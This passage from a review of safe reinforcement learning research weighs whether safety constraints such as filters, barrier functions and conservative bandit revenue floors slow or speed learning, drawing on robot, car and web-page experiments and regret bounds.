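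This answers part of the missing-data argument. The best safe policy never enters an unsafe state, so a learner that already knows which actions are unsafe has no need to know what happens after them. (A neural network might still learn faster with some crashes in its data, if they helped it to predict what happens just short of a crash.)

But the theorem assumes that someone knows the maximal safe set before learning starts, and according to the first view, that knowledge is hard to get. The engineer with the pump, for instance, didn't know how far she could safely turn the dial. With a perfect filter she would have known, but real filters are approximations, and one that blocks too much can permanently rule out the best safe policy.

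The theorem also concerns only the performance that the learner eventually reaches. A filter that made learning a thousand times slower would still satisfy it, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. The theorem compares the result only with the best safe policy, so it can't rule out that the safety requirement lowers performance.

### Tests of safety filters

Oh and colleagues measured learning speed in experiments that trained a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car had to reach a fixed spot without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside such a wall. The car learned using the SAC algorithm with one of two safety filters. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the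 car could come to a stop. The value filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe.

The experiments compared the rollout and value filters with CPO and with unfiltered SAC. Each method ran five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout filter allowed no violations on either task. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC.

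On Goal, both filtered learners ended with about the same return as plain SAC. CPO had a much lower return at that point and caught up only with far more training. On Circle, the learner with the rollout filter ended with a clearly higher return than all the others and learned much faster. Its speed advantage was smaller on Goal, where the car could often drive straight to its target without meeting an obstacle.

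These results fit the view well, but plain SAC wasn't a fully unconstrained learner. Its episodes ended as soon as it broke a rule, so with each violation it lost the rest of the episode's reward and data. A car that could hit the wall, back up and carry on might have learned faster than any of the learners compared.

The count of training steps also leaves out the 2 million simulator steps used to train the filter's fallback policy, 20 times as many as were allotted to learning the Goal task itself. An operator can reuse a filter for other tasks as long as the machine and the definition of failure stay the same, so the extra training per task may end up small.

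### Getting the data somewhere else

If the problem is missing data, an operator can try to collect the data where violations do no harm. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) gives the example of rescue workers who will have three minutes in freezing water before hypothermia sets in. They can practise first in warmer water, where they have fifteen minutes, and gradually move to colder water. Similarly, the paper's method, CLiC, trains a learning algorithm under a loose cost limit and tightens it until it reaches the limit for deployment.

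The first tests of CLiC used small grids, where the learner had to reach a goal and could spend only a limited number of steps in a cold river. On one grid, the only way to the goal crossed five river squares, exactly as many as the limit allowed. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to stay where they were when they trained under that limit from the start, but both learned to cross when trained with CLiC.

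On the other grid, the limit was one river square, and a dry route went around the river. Learners under the strict limit found the dry route, while those whose limit tightened on a fixed schedule got used to wading and kept exceeding the limit after it became strict. Shperberg and colleagues fixed this by tightening the limit only when a learner's results had settled within the current one, and by adding random noise to the learner's behaviour if it got stuck above the limit.

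They then ran a version of the test that would best separate the first two views, applying the same limit to every finished policy but different limits during training. A simulated car learned three crowded Safety Gym tasks over 10 million steps. Under the adjustable schedule, the deployment limit applied in full only to the last 500,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian's return in deployment was 40% to 900% higher with this schedule than when it trained under the strict limit throughout, and it kept to the final limit either way. Increases this large may partly reflect very low baseline returns. CPO gained 15% to 80%, but it often broke the limit with or without CLiC, so its results are harder to use.

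The experiment supports both views. Strict limits in training held the learners back, as the first view predicts, but the operator could avoid much of that loss by relaxing the limits somewhere harmless. An operator who has nowhere harmless to train doesn't have that option. With a fixed schedule, Shperberg and colleagues can at least cap the total violations in advance. If the limit falls steadily from 100 to 25 over 1,000 episodes, the total can reach about 62,500, plus an allowance for errors in CPO's updates, compared with 25,000 under the strict limit.

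Simulation can also reduce the number of trials a learner needs after deployment. In Ni and Kamgarpour's method, the learner practises on many simulated variants of a task, where it doesn't have to be safe. It keeps a good policy for each clearly different variant, along with one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. On the real task, it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in the most promising of the others. If the results don't match the simulator's predictions, it drops that policy and tries the next.

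The best earlier bound for safe learning from scratch grows with S²A, which is 40,000 for a task with 100 states and 4 actions. Ni and Kamgarpour's bound replaces S²A with the number of variants, so this term falls from 40,000 to 50 if 50 variants come close enough to anything the robot is likely to meet. But when tasks can differ in many independent ways, the number of variants grows so quickly that the simulator hardly helps. The factor of 1/Δ² remains in both cases, and their lower bound shows that it can't be removed.

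The safe baseline that SWEET assumes can also come from a simulator or old records. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the learner gets a cautious policy from one of these sources and keeps it as a fallback. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes that action and then switches to the fallback. If the total would reach the budget, it switches immediately instead.

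Between episodes, the learner practises in its own model of the world, where an episode ends whenever the fallback would take over. The learner then gets only the reward the fallback could expect to earn from that point, so it learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better itself. With high probability, every real episode stays within the budget. The paper also bounds cumulative regret, so the method, unlike SWEET, limits how much users lose while it learns. The guarantee requires a fallback that is safe under every plausible model of the real system. If the fallback comes from a simulator, this requires knowing how far the simulator can differ from reality.

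### When outside data are not enough

According to *SLAC* (2025), pouring water, the marks a pen leaves on a surface, and soft objects such as sponges are hard to simulate, and policies trained on poor simulations of them collapse on the real robot. People are even harder to simulate, which matters for systems that work with them, such as recommenders and coding assistants.

Even a robot trained in a fairly good simulator can have errors to unlearn. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a walking robot and a small race car. It found that simply continuing to train a simulated policy on the real machine can destroy what the policy had learned. The learner's estimates of how good each action is come from the simulator, so some are too high for the real robot. Training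 favours those overrated actions, which lead the robot into situations where its estimates are even worse, and performance keeps falling.

Keeping the simulator's data in the training mix and changing the policy more slowly than the estimates produced stable improvement. So simulation gives the robot a head start, but the robot still has to learn in the real world, where the limits on what it may try apply again.

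Old records have a different gap, in that a policy learned from a fixed set of data may encounter situations and actions that the data hardly cover. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) names this as a key difficulty. Records from a system that obeyed the same constraint contain none of the forbidden actions, however many years they go back. Old records help only if another system, or the same one under looser rules, once tried what the learner needs to know about.

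## The view that constraints speed up learning

People who hold this view think that an unconstrained learner wastes many of its trials. A robot that keeps falling over mostly collects data about falling over. If a safety filter keeps it upright, it can use the same trials to learn its task.

### Where the time could be saved

Failure often ends a trial, which makes the later stages of a task hard to learn. Suppose a walking robot needs 200 steps to cross a room and has a 5% chance of falling at each step. It gets across about once in 28,500 attempts, so it learns almost nothing about the far side of the room. If a safety filter cuts the risk to 0.5% per step, the robot gets across in more than a third of its attempts.

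A constraint can also reduce how much the learner has to search. If a safety constraint rules out a fifth of the range of each of a robot's twelve leg motors, only about 7% of the combinations remain. The actual reduction in search is probably smaller, because no learner tries all combinations evenly, and a learner whose unsafe actions are blocked by a filter can still propose them. But the filtered learner encounters fewer kinds of situations, so it has fewer to learn about.

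Constraints may also make the data a system collects more relevant. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner's estimates are generally most accurate where it has the most data. If the finished policy must stay within a limit, data from inside that limit improve the estimates the policy will use.

Finally, recovering from a physical failure delays the next trial. Suppose a robot takes one minute per attempt and ten minutes to recover from a fall. Sixty attempts with thirty falls would take six hours. If a safety filter cut the falls to three, the same attempts would take an hour and a half, so the robot would learn four times as fast even if it learned no more from each attempt. A robot that breaks beyond repair stops learning altogether. The experiments below don't measure this saving because the learners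 trained in simulators, where a reset takes almost no time.

### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function h that gives every state x a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe. The filter allows an action only if

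dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is zero at h = 0 and rises with h. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. If the learner proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets it.

This works only if some available action always meets the condition, so the designer has to know how the system moves. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulate an object on a line. It must stay between −1 and 1, earns more reward the closer it gets to points outside that range, and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. They tried a simple barrier that capped the object's speed at a multiple of its distance from the edge but ignored the limit on braking.

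With a multiple of 3, the object may travel at a speed of 1.5 when it is half a unit from the edge, but it then needs more than one unit to stop. It broke the limit in every episode. With a multiple of 0.5, it may travel at no more than 0.25 at the same point, although it could stop in time from a speed of 1. It was safe in 99.95% of episodes, but its return was −241, compared with −219 for a barrier that took braking into account.

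### Measured speed-ups

In an early example from 2019, Richard Cheng and co-authors added a barrier-function filter to two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. The filter started from an approximate model of the system and used data to estimate how far the real system departed from it. The method also used past corrections to steer the policy towards safer proposals. According to Guerrier and colleagues, both algorithms needed considerably less data with these additions.

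Their survey finds the same pattern in other work. Constrained methods consistently learned from less data and converged faster than unconstrained ones, whether the constraints were strict or probabilistic, or only encouraged safe behaviour. The survey suggests this is because constraints remove unhelpful parts of the search space. It doesn't combine the results into an overall estimate, though, and many of them come from researchers presenting their own constrained methods, who are more likely to publish the cases where those methods did better.

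Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a simulated car to drift around a tightening bend, with and without a safety filter. The learner set a target for how sharply the car should turn and adjusted an estimate of the road's grip, while a separate controller did the steering. The filter predicted the car's motion ten steps ahead and changed the target if the car would otherwise stray more than 1.5 metres from the intended path or point too far away from it. Each episode lasted 18 seconds but ended early if the car was more than 5 metres from the path.

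The filtered learner reached comparable performance in fewer episodes. In the final test, its average heading error was 42% smaller and its average distance from the path was 26% smaller. The filter was still on in that test, so some of the improvement may come from its corrections rather than from better learning. Early in training, the car still drifted far enough off the path to end some episodes, even though the filter was correcting the learner heavily.

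Training took 19 hours 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours 43 minutes without it. If both times cover the same number of episodes, the filter made each episode take about 15% longer. It would then save computing time only if the learner needed at least 13% fewer episodes with it. On a real car, where a crash costs far more than computing time, the filter would be worth using even if it didn't save computing time.

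Contests between robots are a harder test because an opponent can exploit a robot that is too cautious. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated four-legged robots race to each other's touchdown line. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or was at fault in a collision. Their method, S2C, first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the robot to play with the filter on. Robots trained with S2C competed against robots trained with four other methods, which learned safety and the game together through penalties, cost limits or early termination.

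S2C won 76.5% of its games, while the best of the four methods it was compared with won 56%. S2C also avoided safety violations in 90% of games, compared with 84% for that method. All the methods had the same training schedule for the game, so S2C learned more from it, although the schedule doesn't include training the filter. The evidence on speed is weaker because the researchers noticed that tactics such as feints and sudden turns appeared earlier under S2C but give no figures for how much earlier.

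### When the policy and the filter don't fit

In these contests, a filter helped much less if the robot had trained without it. When Wu and colleagues added the S2C filter to the four competing methods after training, safety improved by up to 22 percentage points, but no win rate changed by more than about 7 points. The policies had never learned to work with a filter, so in some situations they repeatedly output unsafe actions, which the filter overrode.

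In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter afterwards did more harm. Three of the four methods won fewer games with it, and the early-termination method's win rate fell from 68% to 46% with no gain in safety. S2C won 77.5% of its games.

FAITH shows a similar effect with a filter that a neural network learns from data. On Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, the full method averaged a return of 19.2 with no violations. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training the policy through the filter, the policy's return fell to 9.0, although it still drove safely in 98% of episodes. The result varied a lot between the three training runs, but the drop is large. A new policy trained from the start through the finished filter reached 18.5. The filter can therefore be reused as long as each new policy trains with it.

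A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Hitting the obstacle didn't end the episode, so the robot could stay there and keep losing reward. SAC never learned to reach the goal without a filter, but it did within about a million steps with a barrier-function filter. When the researchers then turned the filter off, the robot drove straight through the obstacle. It had no experience of collisions, and it assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle if they lay on the way to the goal.

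Fading the filter out during training fixed this. The robot learned to reach the goal sooner than with a permanent filter, and by the end it avoided the obstacle unaided. It could also drive back out if it hit the obstacle. This method exposes the robot to some danger, which is easy to allow in a simulator but may not be on a real machine. An operator who will always leave the filter on has less need to fade it out during training, but will probably have trouble if the filter fails.

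Another way to reduce the learner's dependence on corrections is to penalize it for them. Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, subtracts the size of each correction from the reward, so training favors actions that don't need correcting.

### Filters that are too strict, and filters that forget

An over-restrictive filter can hold back even a policy that has trained with it. Dyna-SAuR learns a model of how the system moves and trains its filter inside that model. The filter keeps the system away from failures and from situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As data accumulate, the predictions become certain in more situations, so the filter can be less restrictive.

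The filter's training includes a penalty for restrictiveness to keep it from blocking too much. Without the penalty, the filter still prevented failures on a cart-pole task, in which a cart had to carry an upright pole close to the end of its track, but the return was lower. On a harder task with a two-legged walker, returns started high and then stopped improving even with the penalty. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the method has trouble expanding the region it is certain about when a system has many moving parts. A filter that speeds up learning at first can therefore limit it later.

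The performance lost to a safety filter also depends on how well the filter fits the machine. Zhang and colleagues had a simulated humanoid walk near areas it must not enter. Without a filter, it stayed out of them in 80% of episodes. Two filters raised this to 99.95%. A strict barrier based on a simplified model of the robot's motion reduced the return by 14%, while FAITH's learned filter reduced it by only 3%. Part of the difference may come from training, because only the policy used with FAITH's filter had been trained with its filter in place.

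Learned filters also weaken the argument that constraints concentrate data where it is useful. A filter can't learn to recognise danger from safe, successful runs alone. FAITH therefore keeps old data on violations and near misses, and sometimes runs a backup policy whose only objective is to minimise harm. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the backup runs with more runs of the ordinary filtered policy, the object on the line stayed safe in 84% of episodes on average, down from 100%. Dyna-SAuR had more failures when its filter was trained without the extra runs that started from states just before a failure. But those runs took place inside the learned model, so the extra data on danger did not require extra accidents.

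### Is it the constraint or the knowledge?

Filters usually contain information that an unfiltered learner has to discover for itself. The drifting car's filter had equations for how the car moves relative to the path, and S2C's filter had already been trained against an adversary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) similarly notes that an earlier filter improved learning but relied on prior information about the system. A learner with a filter therefore has both a constraint and extra knowledge, so its faster learning may come from the knowledge rather than the constraint.

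Separating the effect of a safety filter's constraint from the value of the knowledge behind it would take three learners. An uninformed learner would get neither the filter nor the knowledge. An informed learner would get the knowledge but could act freely. For example, it might practise in the filter's model before its first real trial, or see the filter's safety score for each action it considers. A filtered learner would get the same knowledge but have to obey the filter. After training, all three policies would run behind the same filter, with enough practice beforehand to adapt to it. The trial count would include any trials used to build the filter. The gap between the uninformed and informed learners would measure the value of the knowledge, and the gap between the informed and filtered learners would measure the effect of the constraint.

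None of the studies described here ran this comparison in full, but two ran parts of it and got different results. Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with Infoprop-Dyna, an unfiltered method that also learns a model of the system. Both started with the same 30,000 steps of data for the cart-pole and 4 million for the walker, all collected without safety constraints. On both tasks, the filter reduced failures by a factor of at least 100, but Infoprop-Dyna earned higher returns.

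That counts against the view, though not decisively. The walker's safety rules include a height limit, and Infoprop-Dyna's score includes any reward it earned by exceeding that limit. The two methods also used different learning algorithms.

The obstacle experiment in *Guided by Guardrails* suggests the opposite. In one version, the learner received the barrier function's advice only through the reward, as a penalty near the obstacle for departing from the action the filter would have chosen. The robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle, so knowledge in this form wasn't enough, and the filter's interventions made the difference. But the learner already struggled to learn from penalties, so a penalty was a poor way to pass on knowledge. Besides forbidding collisions, the filter also steered the robot around the obstacle, which amounts to a demonstration. A rule that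 only stopped the robot in front of the obstacle would also have been a constraint, but it might have left the robot stuck there.

An operator who already has a good filter and will keep it on doesn't need to know which part of it helps. Which part helps does matter for limits that add no knowledge, such as a rule that a recommender may not show certain films. Such a rule gives the recommender no information about what viewers like, and showing a viewer a film they dislike rarely ends the trial as a fall does, unless the viewer cancels the subscription. The speed-ups in these robot experiments therefore give little reason to expect a recommender to learn faster under a ban.

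## Whether the cost is paid once or again and again

A constraint might slow learning only at the start, until the system has enough evidence that its experiments won't violate the constraint, or it might slow learning for as long as the system runs. The difference matters because deployed systems may run for years. If a constraint reduces a recommender's clicks by 10,000 every month, the loss after five years is 600,000 clicks, compared with 10,000 if only the first month is affected.

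Most of the theory on this question concerns revenue floors like the one in *Conservative Bandits*. Such a floor slows learning only once, as long as the environment doesn't change.

### Saving up for experiments

The company in that paper, which Wu and colleagues call Zonlex, needs cash to operate, so its revenue can never fall more than 10% below what its existing page would earn. Its manager suspects that some other page would earn much more. But an ordinary bandit algorithm could break the rule almost immediately, because it does most of its exploring early.

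Let μ0 be the existing page's average reward per visitor and α the allowance, here 0.1. After t visitors, the budget is

Z_t = μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_t) − (1 − α)μ0t,

where μ(a_s) is the average reward of the page that visitor s saw. Zonlex obeys the rule as long as the budget never drops below zero.

Suppose the existing page earns 0.5 per visitor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The floor rises by 0.45 with each visitor, so showing the existing page adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested page might earn nothing, which would take 0.45 out. Zonlex therefore has to show the existing page to nine visitors before its first trial. With an allowance of 1% instead, each showing of the existing page adds only 0.005 and a trial that earns nothing takes out 0.495, so Zonlex has to show the existing page to 99 visitors first.

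The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, does the following for each visitor:

1. It uses the data so far to calculate a range of plausible average rewards for each page.
2. It picks the page whose range has the highest upper end, as ordinary UCB does.
3. It works out what the budget would be after showing that page, assuming that every new page earns only the lower end of its range.
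4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the page. Otherwise it shows the existing one.

If every trial took 0.45 from the budget, Zonlex could test new pages on only one visitor in ten. But trials of good pages soon stop reducing the budget and start adding to it. Suppose a new page actually earns 0.6. Once the algorithm's lower confidence bound for the page reaches 0.45, showing it no longer reduces the budget. Once the bound reaches 0.5, each showing adds 0.05 to the budget, as much as a baseline round does.

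The third step also applies the latest estimate to past trials. If the algorithm has shown the page 400 times, raising the lower end of its range from 0.45 to 0.5 adds 20 to the budget at once, enough for 44 trials of pages it has no data on. Trials of a bad page never restore the budget they use, but the algorithm stops choosing that page when the upper end of its range falls below the lower end of a better page's range.

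### An added price or a multiplied one

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0).

n is the number of visitors, K is the number of new pages, and L is a factor that grows very slowly with n and with the confidence the company requires. The first term is the regret of UCB without a constraint. The second is the regret added by the revenue floor, which hardly grows as more visitors arrive because it depends on n only through L.

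A more obvious method, called BudgetFirst, shows only the existing page until the savings would cover the largest loss that UCB might make over the whole period. It then runs UCB freely. That largest loss grows like √n, so a company planning for a longer period has to wait longer before its first experiment. Under BudgetFirst, the safety constraint multiplies the ordinary regret by 1/(αμ0), which is 20 for Zonlex, instead of adding a separate amount to it.

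Suppose Zonlex has four new pages to test and accepts a one in 10,000 chance of failure. L is about 18 by the formula that Wu and colleagues recommend in practice. If we leave out constants, the ordinary regret over a million visitors is about 8,500. The floor adds 1,440 to this under Conservative UCB, while BudgetFirst has a total regret of about 170,000.

The two terms in the bound are equal when n = KL/(αμ0)², which is about 29,000 visitors for Zonlex. After that, the floor accounts for the smaller part of the regret. An allowance ten times smaller makes the wait 100 times longer, so with an allowance of 1%, the terms become equal at about 2.9 million visitors. A busy website may get that many visitors in a few days, but a hospital comparing treatments will probably never have that many patients.

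No algorithm that stays above the floor on average can avoid this kind of loss altogether. Wu and colleagues prove that for any such algorithm, there is some set of page rewards for which the expected regret is at least the larger of K/(51αμ0) and √(Kn)/7.2 (constants rounded). The first term, which comes from the safety constraint, has the same form as in the upper bound but is much smaller. For Zonlex it is about 1.6, compared with 1,440 in the upper bound. The theory therefore establishes how the loss depends on the allowance much more precisely than how many clicks the company will lose.

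Simulations are a better guide to the size of the loss than the upper bound is. Wu and colleagues simulated an existing page that earned 0.5 per visitor, a better page that earned 0.6, and three worse ones that earned 0.4. Over 10,000 visitors, a company that never experimented would earn 1,000 less than if it had always shown the better page. With its constants included, the upper bound allows a loss of more than 5,000 from the floor alone, so it is too loose to be useful here.

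Each simulation result was an average of about 4,000 runs. Over 10,000 visitors, Conservative UCB lost more as the allowance got smaller. With the allowance fixed at 10%, it did nearly as well as UCB once the runs were long enough. It made little difference whether the algorithm was given the existing page's average reward or had to estimate it. An algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end of the run had low regret, but it fell below the floor early on.

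The loss from the safety constraint also depends on how good the existing page is. Each round that shows the existing page loses only the difference between that page and the best one. A company whose page is already close to the best can therefore lose little even with a tiny allowance, especially if most of the alternatives are clearly bad and the algorithm can discard them quickly.

### Most of the price comes from caution about the budget

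Conservative UCB avoids both falling below a company's floor and being unable to prove that the company is above it. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of these two restrictions by giving one version of the algorithm the exact budget, which no real company would know. That version had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while the ordinary version did much worse. The floor itself therefore added very little regret in these simulations, and most of the loss came from pessimistic estimates, which better statistics can reduce.

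They made two improvements. First, the algorithm judges past trials by the rewards actually received, with a small deduction for luck, instead of assuming that every page earns the lower end of its range. Second, when UCB's first choice is too risky, the algorithm looks for another option that is safe enough and might beat the baseline, and uses the baseline only if it finds none.

They tested the improvements on 70 random problems, each with ten options, a 5% allowance and a million rounds. Even in the problem where the new algorithm helped least, the first change reduced regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%.

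*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) uses an even simpler check. The method makes a trial only if the rewards already received would keep the learner above the floor even if the trial earned nothing. This guarantees that the rewards actually received, not just their expected value, stay above the floor. The reward lost to the constraint no longer grows with n. But the method needs a baseline whose reward is constant or stays within a known range. A bank deposit, one of the paper's examples, meets this condition better than a web page does.

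The same kind of result holds when visitors differ. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) studied learners that predict the reward of each action from d features, which can describe both the action and the visitor. The unknown weights on these features are the same for all visitors, so a trial on one visitor also gives information about the others. The safety constraint again adds an amount to the ordinary regret bound that doesn't grow with time, because the algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times. The bound on that number grows roughly as d², so using 100 features instead of 10 could make the added regret about 100 times higher.

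Garcelon and colleagues tested their version for this setting on real ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people. The algorithm had to learn what one new user liked, with an allowance of 1%, and its regret was less than half that of the algorithm by Kazerouni and colleagues. But a company whose service learned separately about each user would incur the loss from the constraint again with every new user, even if it occurred only once per user.

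Less frequent checks also reduce the extra regret that the constraint causes. Suppose Zonlex has to be above its floor only after every 100 visitors. It can start with ten trials. Even if they all earn nothing, the existing page will bring in 45 from the other 90 visitors, which is exactly 90% of the usual 50. Garcelon and colleagues prove a regret bound in which the extra regret shrinks as the checks get further apart, and disappears if the interval is long enough. In the joke experiment, regret also approached that of the unconstrained learner as checks became less frequent. This works only if the timing of the checks is roughly known in advance. If a check may come at any time, the learner has to stay above the floor in every round.

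### When falling back does not restore performance

In a bandit problem, the company can always rebuild its budget by going back to the existing page. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail when actions affect later situations. Suppose a shop tries ordering less stock and runs out. If it goes back to its usual ordering rule, it still has to wait for deliveries. Until they arrive, it earns less than if it had followed the usual rule all along, so going back to that rule may not add anything to its budget.

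Their algorithm therefore needs a stricter test before it tries a policy. It builds a model of the system and makes a pessimistic estimate of the policy's long-run average reward. It then subtracts an allowance for the effects of starting from a bad state, and does the same for every policy it has tried before. If the total is still above the floor, it runs the new policy for a stretch of steps, because a policy's effects take time to appear. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

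The regret of this algorithm still grows like √T over T steps, as it would without the floor. Garcelon and colleagues conclude that being conservative does not hinder learning, but their bound allows the regret added by the floor to keep growing. The number of baseline steps can grow in proportion to √T/α, whereas in ordinary bandits it stays roughly constant. Each baseline step adds the difference between the baseline and the best policy to the regret. Dividing the allowance α by ten could multiply this part of the regret by ten, however long the system runs. This is an upper bound, so the actual regret may be lower.

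The problem mostly disappears if the task restarts regularly from the same state, because the number of episodes spent on the baseline then grows only logarithmically. For tasks that never restart, the proof also assumes that the system can get from any state to any other under every policy, and the bound rises with the longest average time this could take. This assumption may hold for a shop that can always restock, but it fails for a robot that can break beyond repair.

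Garcelon and colleagues simulated a shop with room for six items. Its usual ordering rule earned 0.565 per step, and the best rule earned 0.603. At first the constrained learner had to follow the usual rule, so it lost reward at the same rate. It then began to mix in trials and eventually behaved like the unconstrained learner. A smaller allowance made the first phase longer. In this example the loss from the constraint does look one-off, although the general bound doesn't guarantee that. The unconstrained learner improved sooner but was often below the floor during the first 15,000 of the 70,000 steps.

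### If the rewards change

The delay caused by the floor can be a one-off only if old data stays valid. Conservative UCB can stop treating a page as risky because the page's average reward is fixed, so the range of plausible values keeps narrowing. If visitors' tastes change, the old range may be wrong and the company has to test its pages again. An unconstrained learner would also have to retest, so the question is whether the floor adds further delay each time.

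Wu and colleagues took a first step by studying adversarial rewards, where the new pages' rewards can follow any sequence, as if an opponent who knew the algorithm had chosen them. The existing page still earns a fixed amount. The company runs a bandit algorithm designed for such rewards whenever it would still meet the safety constraint if the next trial earned nothing. Otherwise it shows the existing page.

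The bound on the loss from the safety constraint rises from KL/(αμ0) to KL²/(αμ0)². For Zonlex with four new pages, the bound rises from 80 to 1,600, leaving out L and constants.

The square comes from comparing two rates of growth. After t rounds, the bandit algorithm's possible loss is of order √(Kt), while the total allowance is αμ0t. The allowance overtakes the loss when t is about K/(αμ0)², and the proof allows for the company losing everything it could have earned until then, which seems very pessimistic. In 2016 Wu and colleagues didn't know whether a better algorithm or a tighter proof could remove the square, and the question still appears to be open. An earlier algorithm by Lattimore has much lower regret under adversarial rewards, but it doesn't keep the company above the floor at all times.

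Even the larger loss occurs only once, partly because the theorem measures regret against the single page that does best over the whole period. Suppose one page is best in summer and another in winter. A company that always showed whichever page did better overall would have no regret by this measure, even though it could earn much more by switching every season. The result therefore doesn't show how much a floor costs a company that tries to keep up with change.

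Whether the constraint slows learning again after a change also depends on whether the company can keep the budget it has built up. Suppose Zonlex has shown the 0.6 page to 10,000 visitors and earned 6,000. The floor is 4,500, so its budget is 1,500. If visitors' tastes then change, Zonlex can run more than 3,300 trials that earn nothing without falling below the floor, so the floor probably won't slow its relearning. But the same rule would allow thousands of visitors in a row to bring in no money, which a company short of cash could hardly accept. If the manager resets the budget every quarter, Zonlex has to build it up again each time, and if the limit applies separately in every round, Zonlex can't build up a budget at all.

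How the learner calculates its total reward so far also matters after a change. Conservative UCB values past trials at its current estimate for each page, so its total could be wrong. Du and colleagues add up the rewards actually received, so later changes don't affect the total for past trials.

But both methods also depend on knowing what the baseline would have earned, and this may change too. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019), which applies the floor to learners that choose several items at once, assumes that the baseline's payoff is constant and leaves a changing one to future work. For as long as the existing page's reward can drift, Zonlex may have to keep showing that page to some visitors to find out where the floor is.

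### If the limit itself changes

A safety limit can also change. For example, a car needs to keep a larger distance from the one in front when the road is wet. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) prove in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* that a learner can respect a changing limit in every round if the limit changes slowly enough.

Suppose the maximum safe pressure of the engineer's pump can change by at most 0.01 a day, and she finds out each day's limit only after that day's run. If yesterday's limit was 1, a pressure of 0.99 is certain to be safe today. The simplest algorithm in the paper picks the action that would have been best in the previous round under a slightly tighter limit. The engineer therefore gives up a little pressure every day, for as long as she runs the pump, in case the limit has dropped.

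Hamoud and colleagues compare the learner with the best safe action in each round, so their measure of regret does reflect the cost of keeping up. The regret is at most of order

√((V_f + V_g)T),

where V_f is the total change in the task's losses over T rounds and V_g is the total change in the limit. Suppose the task stays the same. If the limit changes by a total of 100 over a million rounds, the bound is about 10,000, leaving out constants. If it moves by 0.01 in every round, the total change is 10,000 and the bound is about 100,000. With steady movement like this, doubling the number of rounds also doubles the bound, so the price recurs at a constant rate.

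The moving limit accounts for only part of this bound. An earlier bound for fixed limits already contains √(V_f T), because the learner has to keep up with a changing task. The guarantee also requires that the learner see the whole loss function and the whole limit after each round, that it start from a safe action, and that some action in every round satisfy the limit by a minimum margin. If the limit can change abruptly, safety may be impossible to guarantee.

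When limits change arbitrarily, a learner loses much more reward, even if it is allowed to break them sometimes. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) cites a 2009 proof that no algorithm can make both its regret and its total violation grow more slowly than time in this case. Algorithms for this case therefore guarantee only a fraction of the best possible reward. A lower bound in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) shows that an algorithm whose violations grow more slowly than time can't guarantee a fraction above 1/(1 + 1/ρ), where ρ is the safety margin. If ρ is 0.1, that fraction is one eleventh. This is the worst case of a recurring loss, but few deployed systems face limits that change as if chosen to defeat them.

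### Experiments with changing conditions

Coursey and colleagues repeatedly changed the conditions while their simulated robots were learning. The running robot lost or regained a leg every million steps. The robot arm switched tasks every 2 million steps and went through the same three tasks twice. All the methods broke the safety limits more often just after a change, although the limits stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first switched from closing a tap to pushing a button, and again when it returned to the button.

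When the running robot returned to an earlier condition, the constrained method CPO had lost about 59% of the reward it had gained there, compared with 24% for unconstrained PPO. CPO had to relearn more each time, which looks like a recurring setback, but the constraint may not be the cause. Two other constrained methods lost only 28% and 24%, and they were built on PPO, whereas CPO was built on a different algorithm, TRPO. A four-legged robot showed the same pattern. CPO lost 30%, while PPO and the two constrained methods based on it lost at most about 2%.

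Coursey and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by penalising changes to the parts of the neural network that had mattered in earlier tasks. Combined with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, this prevented the jump in violations on the robot arm, but the arm then succeeded at its tasks only 14% of the time. The experiments clearly show that safety violations can recur, but not whether constrained learners took longer than unconstrained ones to recover after each change, as they would if constraints slowed learning each time.

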